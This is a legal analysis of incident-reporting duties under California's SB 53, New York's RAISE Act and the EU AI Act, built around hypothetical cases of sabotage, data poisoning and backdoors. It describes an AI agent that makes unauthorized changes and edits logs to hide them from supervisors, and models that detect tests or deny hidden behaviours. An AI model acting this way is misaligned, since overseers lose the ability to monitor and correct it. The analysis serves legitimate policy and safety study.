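In Case A, the employee clearly had no permission to sabotage the run, and the sabotage corrupted the weights. If the unfinished model already counts as a frontier model, and if sabotage through code and settings counts as modifying weights, the only unmet requirement is an injury. The millions of dollars in lost computing time do not count as one, and an injury is unlikely to occur because the company has deleted the model.

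Case B fits the definition less well. The outsider never touched the company's systems and did not need its permission to publish the text. The poisoning also happened during pretraining, which is less naturally described as "modification". Even if someone had been injured, the developer could reasonably argue that the weights category did not apply.

The injury condition makes the biggest difference in Case C. The insider had no permission to add the poisoned examples, fine-tuning is a modification under the act's wording, and the company released the model. The only reason California has no right to a report under this category is that nobody happened to use the backdoor. The security failure would have been just as serious if someone had.

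In Case D, an AI agent makes the unauthorized change. This doesn't exclude the case, because the weights category does not require the culprit to be human. An agent's permissions may be vaguer than an employee's, but this agent edited logs to hide its actions from its supervisors, which is good evidence that they had not allowed them. The edited logs matter more for the deception category. Under the weights category, Case D could qualify only on the causal reading, and even then it fails because there was no injury.

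A developer could still report any of these cases to the state voluntarily. But the exemption from public-records requests covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and a report of an event that doesn't meet that definition might not be exempt. This gives a cautious company a reason not to report a near miss.

### When an injury follows later

A variation on Case C shows how the deadlines work. The company discovers the poisoned examples on 1 March and withdraws the model, but a hospital keeps running an old copy under a separate contract. On 10 June, someone who knows the trigger uses it to disrupt the hospital's software, and a patient is injured. The company hears about the injury on 20 June and finds the trigger in the hospital's logs on 25 June.

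The company had no critical safety incident to report in March, but it probably does in June. One injured person is enough, and the injury does not have to be serious, whereas the act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The company might argue that the attacker's conduct in June caused the injury, not the earlier tampering, but this argument looks weak because the injury would not have happened without the backdoor, and backdoors are dangerous because they allow this kind of misuse.

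In the text on Counsel Stack, the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the act does not define discovery. The report is due by 5 July if the period began on 20 June, when the company knew about both the tampering and the injury, or by 10 July if it began on 25 June, when the company connected the two.

Data breach laws offer a partial comparison. Many states, including California, give companies time to determine the scope of a breach before notifying people. Connecticut's attorney general is stricter and counts that state's 60-day notification deadline from when a company "becomes aware of suspicious activity" (Data Protection Report, *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement*, 2025). SB 53 has no extension for investigations. Trade groups asked for flexibility because a developer might not know all the facts within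 15 days, but the legislature kept the fixed deadline. It also allowed developers to amend their reports when they learn more, which suggests it expected some first reports to be incomplete.

A developer with good reason to think that tampering has injured someone would therefore be unwise to wait for proof before reporting it. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike in Connecticut, however, suspicious activity alone doesn't start the reporting period, because California doesn't recognize this kind of incident until someone has been injured.

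If the company had learned of the patient's injury first, treated it as an ordinary malfunction, and found the poisoned examples only in September, the 15 days would probably start in September. The reporting section sets no deadline for finding the cause of an injury, so a company that investigates slowly also postpones its duty to report. A long delay might be innocent, since sabotage can look like a bug.

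The 24-hour deadline for incidents that put people in imminent danger is of limited use here because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and tampering with weights does not become one until it has injured somebody. The deadline therefore did not apply on 1 March, when the company learned that a model with a great many users had a working backdoor. It could apply after the patient's injury in June if other copies were still running and more people were in immediate danger. According to the committee's September analysis, the 24-hour alert is in addition to the 15-day report.

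The order of the amendments probably explains this gap. Wiener agreed to the 24-hour rule in July 2025, when the weights category still had no injury condition. The committee gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped create a bioweapon, which suggests the committee wanted the authorities to hear of a danger before anyone was hurt. At that point, the rule would also have covered a newly discovered backdoor that put lives at immediate risk. The September amendment ended that coverage without changing the wording of the 24-hour rule.

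## California: harm, loss of control and deception by the model

SB 53's other three categories of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model. Of these three, only deception does not require actual harm, so it is the most likely reason for a developer to report tampering that it caught before anyone got hurt.

### A ruined run worth more than $1 billion

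The harm category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". In the copy of the act on AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, and it must come from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must also do at least one of three things:

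- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Case A, in which an employee sabotages a training run, cost the company far less than $1 billion. Suppose instead that the run had used 100,000 processors for 200 days at $2.50 per processor-hour, for a total of 480 million processor-hours and $1.2 billion. Suppose also that every checkpoint was corrupt, so the company deleted the model and had nothing left from the run.

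This is arguably a large enough loss of property. The act counts intangible property, which should include model weights, and it does not require the property to belong to someone other than the developer. The company could dispute the amount, because a half-trained model has no market price, but the replacement cost is an obvious measure. That cost depends heavily on which clean checkpoints survived. If there is one from day 150, the company would have to repeat only 50 days of training, at a cost of $300 million.

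Case A doesn't qualify, even with $1.2 billion in damage, because the model did none of the three things on the list. The employee damaged the model. Even if the sabotage was a cyberattack, it wouldn't count, because the cyberattack has to be the model's own conduct. If the employee had used an AI coding assistant to write the malicious code, a frontier model would have been involved, but under human direction.

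The items on the list were chosen deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September 2025 analysis that each one is a capability that used to require expert knowledge. The committee was following advice from the governor's expert group to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of earlier technology, and sabotage by an angry employee with a password is a much older risk.

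SB 53 also provides that a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, is not damage to property. If sabotage cost $300 million in computing time and news of it took $5 billion off the company's market value, the loss that counts under the act would still be $300 million. The exclusion mainly stops a fall in share price from making a modest incident count as a catastrophe. It does not remove the cost of the run itself, so it isn't the reason the $1.2 billion example fails.

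The requirement of a single incident could matter if a saboteur spread the damage over several training runs. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of the bill also counted losses from a single "scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, an employee who ruined three runs worth $400 million each over a summer would have passed $1 billion in total. Under the final text, each run might count separately.

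For the same financial loss, the duty to report could depend on whether a person or an AI agent did the damage. If the agent in Case D had ruined the same $1.2 billion run, a frontier model would arguably have evaded its developer's control and destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The harm category could then apply even though nobody outside the company lost anything. The developer might reply that the risk was not foreseeable, but the act already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight.

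The harm category does not cover Cases B and C as they stand. The backdoor in Case C may well have created a catastrophic risk during the weeks the model was on the market, for example if the trigger unlocked help with biological weapons. But nobody used the trigger, so the risk never materialized.

### Loss of control

The loss-of-control category requires "death or bodily injury", which rules out all four test cases. The act does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear what the category would cover if someone were injured later.

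In writing about AI safety, "loss of control" usually means that a model acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. In everyday language, it can also mean that somebody else has taken over. Case C could fit that everyday meaning, because anyone who knew the trigger could make the model do something its developer had forbidden. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection uses the AI safety meaning. It treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and its examples include a system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing into other boats. The act also suggests this meaning, because it has a separate category for unauthorized access to the weights.

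If that is the right meaning, only Case D comes close to qualifying. Even there, it is unclear how much control a developer must lose, or for how long. The engineer who found the altered logs could presumably have shut the agent down within minutes. Depending on the interpretation, the company either lost control when the agent made its first unauthorized change or never lost it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, suggests facts that would make the term easier to apply, such as how much time and effort it took to stop the model. The act mentions none of these facts, and it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a general power to define the term by regulation.

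The July version would have made the missing definition a bigger problem because it also counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Case D might then have been reportable simply because the company had to clean its data and repeat some training.

### The elements of deception

The deception category has five elements, and an event must meet all of them:

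1. A frontier model is the one acting.
2. It uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer.
3. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
5. The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The July text contained only the first four conditions. Later amendments added the fifth. They left this as the only category that requires no harm, but made it considerably harder to satisfy.

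The act does not define "deceptive techniques" either. The term could mean that the model must intend to mislead someone. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is especially hard to establish if it depends on an AI agent's intentions, which engineers have no agreed way of measuring. The term could also be read to depend only on conduct, so that a model uses a deceptive technique if it does something that tends to give the developer a false belief and that helps the model achieve its goal.

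The second reading seems more workable, and the wording gives it some support. A "technique" is a method, which people can usually identify from the outside. The act also defines an AI model as a system that may work toward "explicit or implicit objectives", so the drafters referred to a model's objectives without settling whether it has a mind. This reading still requires some notion of purpose, because the model must use the technique "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so an agent that gives a wrong answer because it misread a file hasn't deceived anyone in this sense.

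It probably doesn't matter how the model came to be deceptive, because the definition isn't limited to deception that emerges by itself. If an insider deliberately trained a model to deceive its developer, and the model then did so, it would still be using deceptive techniques. The drafters do seem to have been thinking mainly of deception that emerges by itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the governor's expert group as warning that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including ways around oversight.

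It matters whom the model deceives, because the definition refers to the controls or monitoring of "its frontier developer", meaning the company that developed the deceptive model. Suppose a company rents an AI agent from a competitor to work on a training run, and the agent hides its changes from the company's engineers. The agent has deceived a customer, and its own developer may not know. The deception category would probably not apply unless the agent had also subverted the competitor's monitoring. The drafters used a wider phrase in the definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", but they did not use it here.

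### Whether a backdoored model deceives anyone

The models in Cases B and C have backdoors, so a developer that tests either model without the trigger will see nothing wrong and may conclude it is safe.

That conclusion is false, and the attacker wanted the developer to reach it. Safety tests are also plausibly part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", so a backdoored model arguably subverts them by deception whenever it passes one.

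The argument is weak for an ordinary backdoor. The model responds to the testers as it would to anyone else who left out the trigger, and it doesn't tell them anything untrue. In Case C, the insider deceived the company by slipping poisoned examples into its data, and in Case B, the outsider disguised an attack as ordinary web text. Both used a model as the instrument, but a person's deception isn't enough because the definition requires a model that "uses" deceptive techniques.

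Two variations would strengthen the argument. In the first, the insider trains the model to recognize signs that it is being tested and to hide the unwanted behaviour until the signs disappear. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. People blamed the company for that deception, not the cars. But if a language model did the same to its developer's tests, it would be hard to describe its conduct without a word like "deceptive", and the purpose would clearly be to get past the developer's controls.

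In the second variation, testers ask the model whether it has any hidden behaviours, and it denies having them. Whether this is deception depends on whether the denial conflicts with information the model has. A model that cannot describe its own backdoor is merely wrong when it denies having one, but the case for deception is much stronger if the model can describe the backdoor under some conditions and still denies having it when its developer asks.

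The basic versions of Cases B and C therefore probably do not meet the first two elements, because people, rather than the model, did the deceiving. Case A does not meet them either, because a corrupted model that produces bad text is not deceiving anyone, even if the saboteur lied to colleagues.

### When a red team finds the problem

Developers usually find hidden behaviours by looking for them, for example through red-teaming, which means attacking or provoking their own system to discover its weaknesses. The fourth element excludes deception that occurs within an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion makes sense because researchers often build artificial situations that encourage models to lie, and requiring a report each time a model did so would create a lot of paperwork and penalize the companies that test most thoroughly.

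The exclusion depends on where the deception took place, not where the developer discovered it. Suppose an agent falsifies a progress report during ordinary work on Monday, and nobody notices. On Friday a red team provokes the same behaviour in a test, and engineers search the logs and find Monday's report. The exclusion covers Friday's deception but not Monday's. If the behaviour has only appeared in the red team's test, the developer has nothing to report, because all of it is excluded.

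A developer whose red team finds a deceptive model therefore has an incentive not to search the records of the model's real use, because it may discover something it has to report. The incident-reporting section of SB 53 contains no express duty to search, and a developer that retrains the model without searching may never learn of an event outside the evaluation.

The meaning of "this behavior" is less clear. On a narrow reading, the exclusion applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the particular kind of deception that occurred. Arnold and Llerena take roughly this view of the tests that preceded the summer 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They say the exclusion arguably did not apply to an attack on a real company, because OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking ability on a contained task. By the same reasoning, if a model secretly alters the grading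 software during a mathematics test, the exclusion does not cover its deception, because the test was about mathematics.

On a broader reading, the exclusion would cover any evaluation meant to provoke bad behaviour. This would be convenient for developers, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "this", which refers to the use of deceptive techniques to subvert controls. A search for backdoors, like the one in Case B, is an intermediate case. The testers want to make the model reveal its triggered behaviour, and they may also be testing whether it will lie about it. The exclusion probably applies if the model has been trained to deny the backdoor and the testers question it about that, but probably not if the model unexpectedly deletes the testers' records.

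### What an audit for hidden behaviour can prove

A developer that suspects tampering may have to work out from the model alone what someone has trained it to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated investigator can do this. The researchers made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights are freely available, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

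The researchers trained some copies of the model on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour when asked. Combining these methods for each behaviour produced 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second AI model, which had the right answer, counted the attempt as a success if any guess matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

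With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect model then continued as plain text rather than in the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal computations did worse than the best tool, and one meant to steer the model toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

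The averages combine very different results. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Results also varied by behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17.

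These results roughly indicate what evidence a developer might have when it decides whether to report. A successful audit could reveal the hidden behaviour, which the developer needs to know to judge the risk. An audit might also help establish deception. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed readily before they were trained not to, and interpret this as a sign that the models were aware of their hidden behaviours. A denial after that training looks more like concealment than ignorance, though the training may have damaged the model's ability to describe itself.

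The evidence would have serious limits in a real case. In the experiment, an audit succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right, according to a grader that knew the answer. A developer would have no such grader and would need further tests to choose between the guesses. A failed audit would prove very little, since even the best tool failed in 42% of attempts. Frontier developers can use much stronger investigator models than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the models they need to investigate are also stronger than Llama 3.3.

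According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), simple detectors that read a model's internal state can help determine whether it has a hidden objective, but not what that objective is. The paper's own method is to train the model to report its objectives. A company using this method would want to keep an untouched copy of the model, because the further training changes the evidence.

An audit cannot by itself satisfy the fourth element either. If the model deceived only an investigator whose job was to make it reveal a hidden behaviour, the deception probably happened in an excluded evaluation. An audit also does not show who planted the behaviour. In Case C, the poisoned examples in the old data set would be far better evidence of that than any answer from the model. The company's logs would show how the model behaved with real users.

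### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena consider the fifth element the hardest to satisfy. They point out that the ability to hack autonomously makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in what models can do. They also think the Hugging Face hack, which injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, is rather remote from the mass casualties or enormous losses in the statute.

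The word "demonstrates" is part of the difficulty. It could mean that the deception must itself make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by disabling a safeguard, or that it must reveal an existing danger. The second meaning is closer to the ordinary sense of the word, and a legislative finding at the start of the act supports it. According to that finding, incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in models and may threaten the public. A government that wants to learn about emerging dangers would want evidence of them even if the incident itself did not make a catastrophe more likely.

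"Increased" also needs a point of comparison, and the act doesn't provide one. The developer's own published assessment may be the most practical choice. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, so there is often a written record of how dangerous the company thought the model was. If the company relied on evidence that a model would not interfere with monitoring, and the model then interfered with it, the risk is higher than the company believed. For an unreleased model, the company's internal risk assessments could serve the same purpose.

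The size of the increase would depend on what the model could do outside its developer's control. A deceptive model that can barely write working code poses little risk of killing 50 people. For a backdoored model, the increase would depend on what the trigger makes the model do. A backdoor that produces gibberish, like the one Souly and colleagues tested, would be very unlikely to qualify, while one that makes the model give expert help with a nerve agent might. The act also excludes risks from information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models, so a backdoor that made the model recite a public chemistry textbook would not count.

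### Case D: the agent that edits its logs

Case D fits the deception category better than the other test cases do. The agent runs on the company's own frontier model, and it edited the logs its supervisors rely on to see what it has done. Editing those logs is a deceptive technique on almost any definition, and it directly subverts monitoring. The evaluation exclusion doesn't apply because the agent did this during ordinary work.

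The company would still have to establish three things. The first is that the agent edited the logs to hide the unauthorized change. Agents often delete temporary files and rewrite messy records, and a badly designed tool could overwrite a log by accident. Concealment would be more likely if the agent had removed only the entries about the change, or if its written reasoning mentioned avoiding detection. Engineers could also repeat the task many times, telling the agent in half the runs that nobody would read the logs. If it edited them mainly when it expected someone to look, concealment would be the best explanation. These repeated runs would be evaluations, but the original incident would still have happened outside an evaluation.

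The company would also have to rule out that a person was directing the agent. If an employee told the agent to change the data and hide the evidence, the agent was following instructions, and the employee would more naturally be considered the deceiver. The definition might still apply if the agent knew that the company prohibited the change and chose its own way of hiding it. If an attacker had planted the behaviour in the agent's model months earlier, the agent would still be using deceptive techniques with nobody directing it at the time.

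The third and most difficult matter is the increase in catastrophic risk, which depends largely on what the agent changed. If it copied some test questions into the training data so that the next model would score better, that cheating would be only remotely connected to a catastrophe. The case for increased risk would be much stronger if the agent had removed examples that taught the next model to accept correction from humans, or added ones that taught it to conceal its actions. The next model would then be more likely to evade its developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The company would still have to consider whether the evasion could foreseeably contribute to deaths or losses on the required scale.

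These questions take time to answer, which makes it hard to say when the 15 days begin. Suppose an engineer finds the altered logs on 1 April. By 20 April, the team is confident that the agent was hiding its actions. On 12 May, after testing what the changed data does to a model, it concludes that the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report could be due on 16 April, 5 May or 27 May, depending on which event counts as discovery. The law's wording best supports 27 May, because the company had not established one of the required elements before 12 May.

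Arnold and Llerena object to this arrangement more generally. They think incident reports should help the authorities find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, and that the law should not require a company to know the answer before it reports. To be safe, a developer in Case D could report by 16 April and file an amended report later, as SB 53 allows.

The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger could also apply, since deception by a model can be a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt. If the agent in Case D had changed a model that was already controlling hospital equipment and hidden the changes, and the company had concluded that all five elements were present, the company would have had to alert an appropriate authority within a day. If a human saboteur had made and hidden the same changes, that deadline would not have applied until somebody was injured.

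## New York: the same definition with a different clock and rulemaking power

New York's final RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way. In the text on the New York State Senate's website, unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Cases A, B and C fall outside the act for the same reasons as in California, and Case D again depends on the deception category.

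The legislature first passed a very different definition that would have required developers to report some tampering that hurt nobody. The final act gives developers less time to report than California does. It also lets a state office make rules, which might restore some of the reporting that the earlier definition would have required.

### The definition that passed in June 2025

The first version of the RAISE Act passed on 12 June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. It required large developers to report "safety incidents". According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a safety incident was either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

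- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, "including controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model";
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

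The second item on the list omits modification, which SB 53 includes in its weights category. The June bill covered tampering under the third item instead, so the main issue would have been whether the developer's safeguards had failed. That would have avoided much of the argument about whether someone who poisons data has "modified" the weights.

SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, required an incident to increase the risk of a critical harm. The June bill required only "evidence of an increased risk," which an incident can provide by revealing a danger without adding to it.

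### The four cases under the June bill

Case C would have been reportable if the backdoor could do enough damage. The insider got poisoned examples past whatever rules protected the fine-tuning data, the company's tests missed the result, and the company released the model. That seems clearly to be a critical failure of controls on modification. The rest depends on what the trigger does, as under the deception category. If it was dangerous enough, the company would have had evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even though nobody used it.

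According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The company's one decent counterargument would have been that an attack through a secret backdoor is not a probable consequence of releasing a model it believed was clean. But people who plant triggers presumably expect someone to use them, and a check of the fine-tuning data would have exposed this one.

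Case D fits the first item on the list, since the agent changed training data without being asked. The company would not have had to decide whether the agent was being deceptive. The June definition also had no exception for evaluations, so even behaviour that a red team provoked could have been reportable if it was alarming enough. The company would still have needed evidence of increased risk, which again depends on what the agent changed.

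If every engineer on the team could change the code without a colleague's approval, the company in Case A could have argued that it had no control to fail. That defence would be odd, because it would most help the most careless companies. The stronger objection to reporting is that the ruined model was useless and the company deleted it. The incident is still evidence about the company, since an employee who can corrupt a frontier training run unnoticed for weeks could have planted something worse. That is a real concern, but much more would have to go wrong before it led to 100 deaths, so Case A was probably not reportable.

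Case B is weaker still because the outsider never got past any control on who could modify the model. Software that filters junk out of web text is a technical control in a loose sense, and it missed the poisoned documents, but the testers caught the backdoor before release. The answer could change if the developer had already released another model trained on the same web pages, because the discovery would then be evidence about a model in public use.

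Cases A and B also depend on whether an unfinished model counted. The June bill covered models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million, so it had much the same ambiguity as the final act.

### The governor's amendments

Governor Hochul made her approval in December 2025 conditional on changes she had negotiated, known as a chapter amendment, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

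The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The clause about controls on modification was lost with the rest of the old text, and the memorandum's quoted objection does not single it out. "Critical failure" was certainly a vague term, but so is "deceptive techniques", which the new text introduced.

Other changes broadened the act. The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 people to more than 50, and the duty to report now covers frontier developers of every size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final act also dropped the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" conditions. None of these changes requires a developer to report tampering that it catches in time, because the weights category now requires an injury.

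### When the 72 hours start

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define discovery. New York gives 72 hours, starting either from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred or from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The act joins the two triggers with "or", and the sensible reading is that whichever comes first starts the clock. A company might claim that it can choose the later one, but then it could put off its report indefinitely by never making a formal determination, and the words about reasonable belief would have no effect.

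Gluck says the reasonable-belief standard, which was already in the June bill, helped raise the threshold for reporting. But the standard also seems to make reports due earlier, since a developer has to report before it is certain an incident has occurred.

However, the belief must be about a critical safety incident. A developer that strongly suspects sabotage, or has even proved it, has no deadline in New York as long as it has no reason to think anyone has been hurt or to suspect a model of deception. The engineers in Case A could investigate for months without starting the 72-hour clock.

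The standard matters a lot once somebody is hurt. In the earlier variation on Case C, where a patient was injured at a hospital still running an old copy of the model, the California report was due on 5 or 10 July. In New York, the company arguably knew enough to form a reasonable belief on 20 June, when it heard about the injury, because it already knew about the backdoor and the old copy. The report would then be due on 23 June, two days before the company found the trigger in the hospital's logs. If the belief became reasonable only when the company found the trigger, the report would be due on 28 June.

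It can be harder to say when a company has learned something. The saboteur knows about the sabotage from the first day, but courts generally don't attribute an employee's knowledge to a company when the employee is acting against it. The question is harder when a support engineer knows about the injury, a data engineer knows about the poisoned examples, and neither has spoken to the other, because courts differ on how far to combine what separate employees know. A developer can avoid this problem by making sure that reports of injuries reach the people who investigate tampering.

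Case D shows how far apart the two states' deadlines can be. On the earlier timeline, California's wording best supports a deadline of 27 May, 15 days after the company concluded that the catastrophic risk was materially higher. New York's deadline is 15 May at the latest, three days after that conclusion. By 20 April the team was confident that the agent had been hiding its actions. If the team could also see by then that the agent had removed safety examples from the training data, New York might require the report by 23 April.

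This partly answers Arnold and Llerena's objection that a company shouldn't have to establish that a model was deceptive and dangerous before reporting, though the company still needs facts that point to both. A company that tells New York in April that it reasonably believes an incident has occurred will also find it awkward to tell California that it discovered the incident in May. New York's clock may therefore determine the timing of both reports.

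New York's law matches California's on the contents of the report, the option to amend it later, and the separate 24-hour alert for imminent danger.

### Whether a rule could require reports of tampering

These reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include "post-critical safety incident information", plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

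The word "additional" suggests that DIGIT could use this power to require a report of Case C. A requirement is additional only if it goes beyond what the act already requires, and the act's list of examples is explicitly incomplete. The subject is also within the act's scope, because large developers must already describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders and outsiders. DIGIT could create a separate tampering notice without changing the four categories of critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists the office's rulemaking power among the protections that go beyond California's law, which suggests that supporters expected the power to matter.

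A developer challenging the rule would first argue that the act authorizes DIGIT to "adopt" rules that implement it, but only to "consider" additional reporting. This argument is weak, because a power to consider requirements would have little point if the office could never impose them. The developer would have a better argument based on the act's examples. Courts often limit a general phrase to things similar to the examples that accompany it, and each example here concerns something the act already regulates. The example of information that follows a critical safety incident also requires that an incident has occurred.

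The legislative history is the most serious obstacle. The legislature passed a definition that covered failures of controls on modification, then repealed it and adopted one that requires an injury. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on smoking, partly because the council had made policy choices on which the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer would say that DIGIT was restoring by rule what the legislature had removed. DIGIT could reply that the health council relied on a very general power to protect public health, while the RAISE Act specifically mentions additional reporting.

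DIGIT probably has the power to ask for some information about tampering that causes no injury, depending on the form of the rule. A requirement to include unauthorized modifications in a periodic report on how a developer protects its weights would be fairly easy to defend. A new category of incident with its own 72-hour deadline would be harder to defend because it would look much more like the repealed definition.

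Even under a valid rule, the exemption from public-records requests might not cover a tampering notice, as with voluntary reports in California, so a developer might have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets. The act's penalties also might not apply, because they cover a failure to send a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", which may not include a document that only a rule requires.

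DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any such rule by early December 2026. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only on 21 September, and said the state could also look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. She also planned to explore ways to build on the act in the coming months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Neither article mentions tampering. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments for 60 days, so only an emergency rule could be proposed in December and be in force when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

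DIGIT can also recommend changes to the law in the annual report it must publish starting in January 2028. By then it will have received a year of incident reports, but it will learn little from them about tampering that injured nobody, because developers don't have to report it.

### Penalties for not reporting

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. An earlier print of the New York bill, also on the New York State Senate's website, set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and it may be less than the cost of the computing time lost in Case A.

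Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, because the act gives private parties no right to sue. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, a week after DIGIT opened its registration portal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

One provision lets a large developer argue that another person was responsible for harm caused by a critical safety incident. A company could use it to blame a saboteur inside the company for a patient's injury. The provision would not excuse the company for missing the 72-hour reporting deadline, because it concerns responsibility for the harm.

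## EU AI Act: what counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act lists more kinds of harm than the two American laws. A provider may have to report damage to property or a breach of people's rights, even if nobody is physically injured. But the Act's definition is poorly suited to sabotage, because it requires that a listed harm has actually happened and that an AI system caused it.

### The definition and the duty to report

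Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the way critical infrastructure is run;
- "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

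Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act gives no number of days, so the Code of Practice supplies the deadlines. The duty to keep track starts before any harm occurs. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission thinks that evidence of what led to an incident is easily lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. A company that finds tampering therefore has a reason to keep the evidence even if it has nothing to report yet.

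The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law amending the Act, changed neither provision. In the official text, its only changes to the Act's definitions concern safety components and company sizes.

### The draft guidance on high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official explanation of the definition. Article 73 imposes a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the draft expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models.

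The Commission does not appear to have finished the draft. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus. Finishing it is not urgent, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, Article 73 applies to almost nothing, but Article 55(1)(c) already applies.

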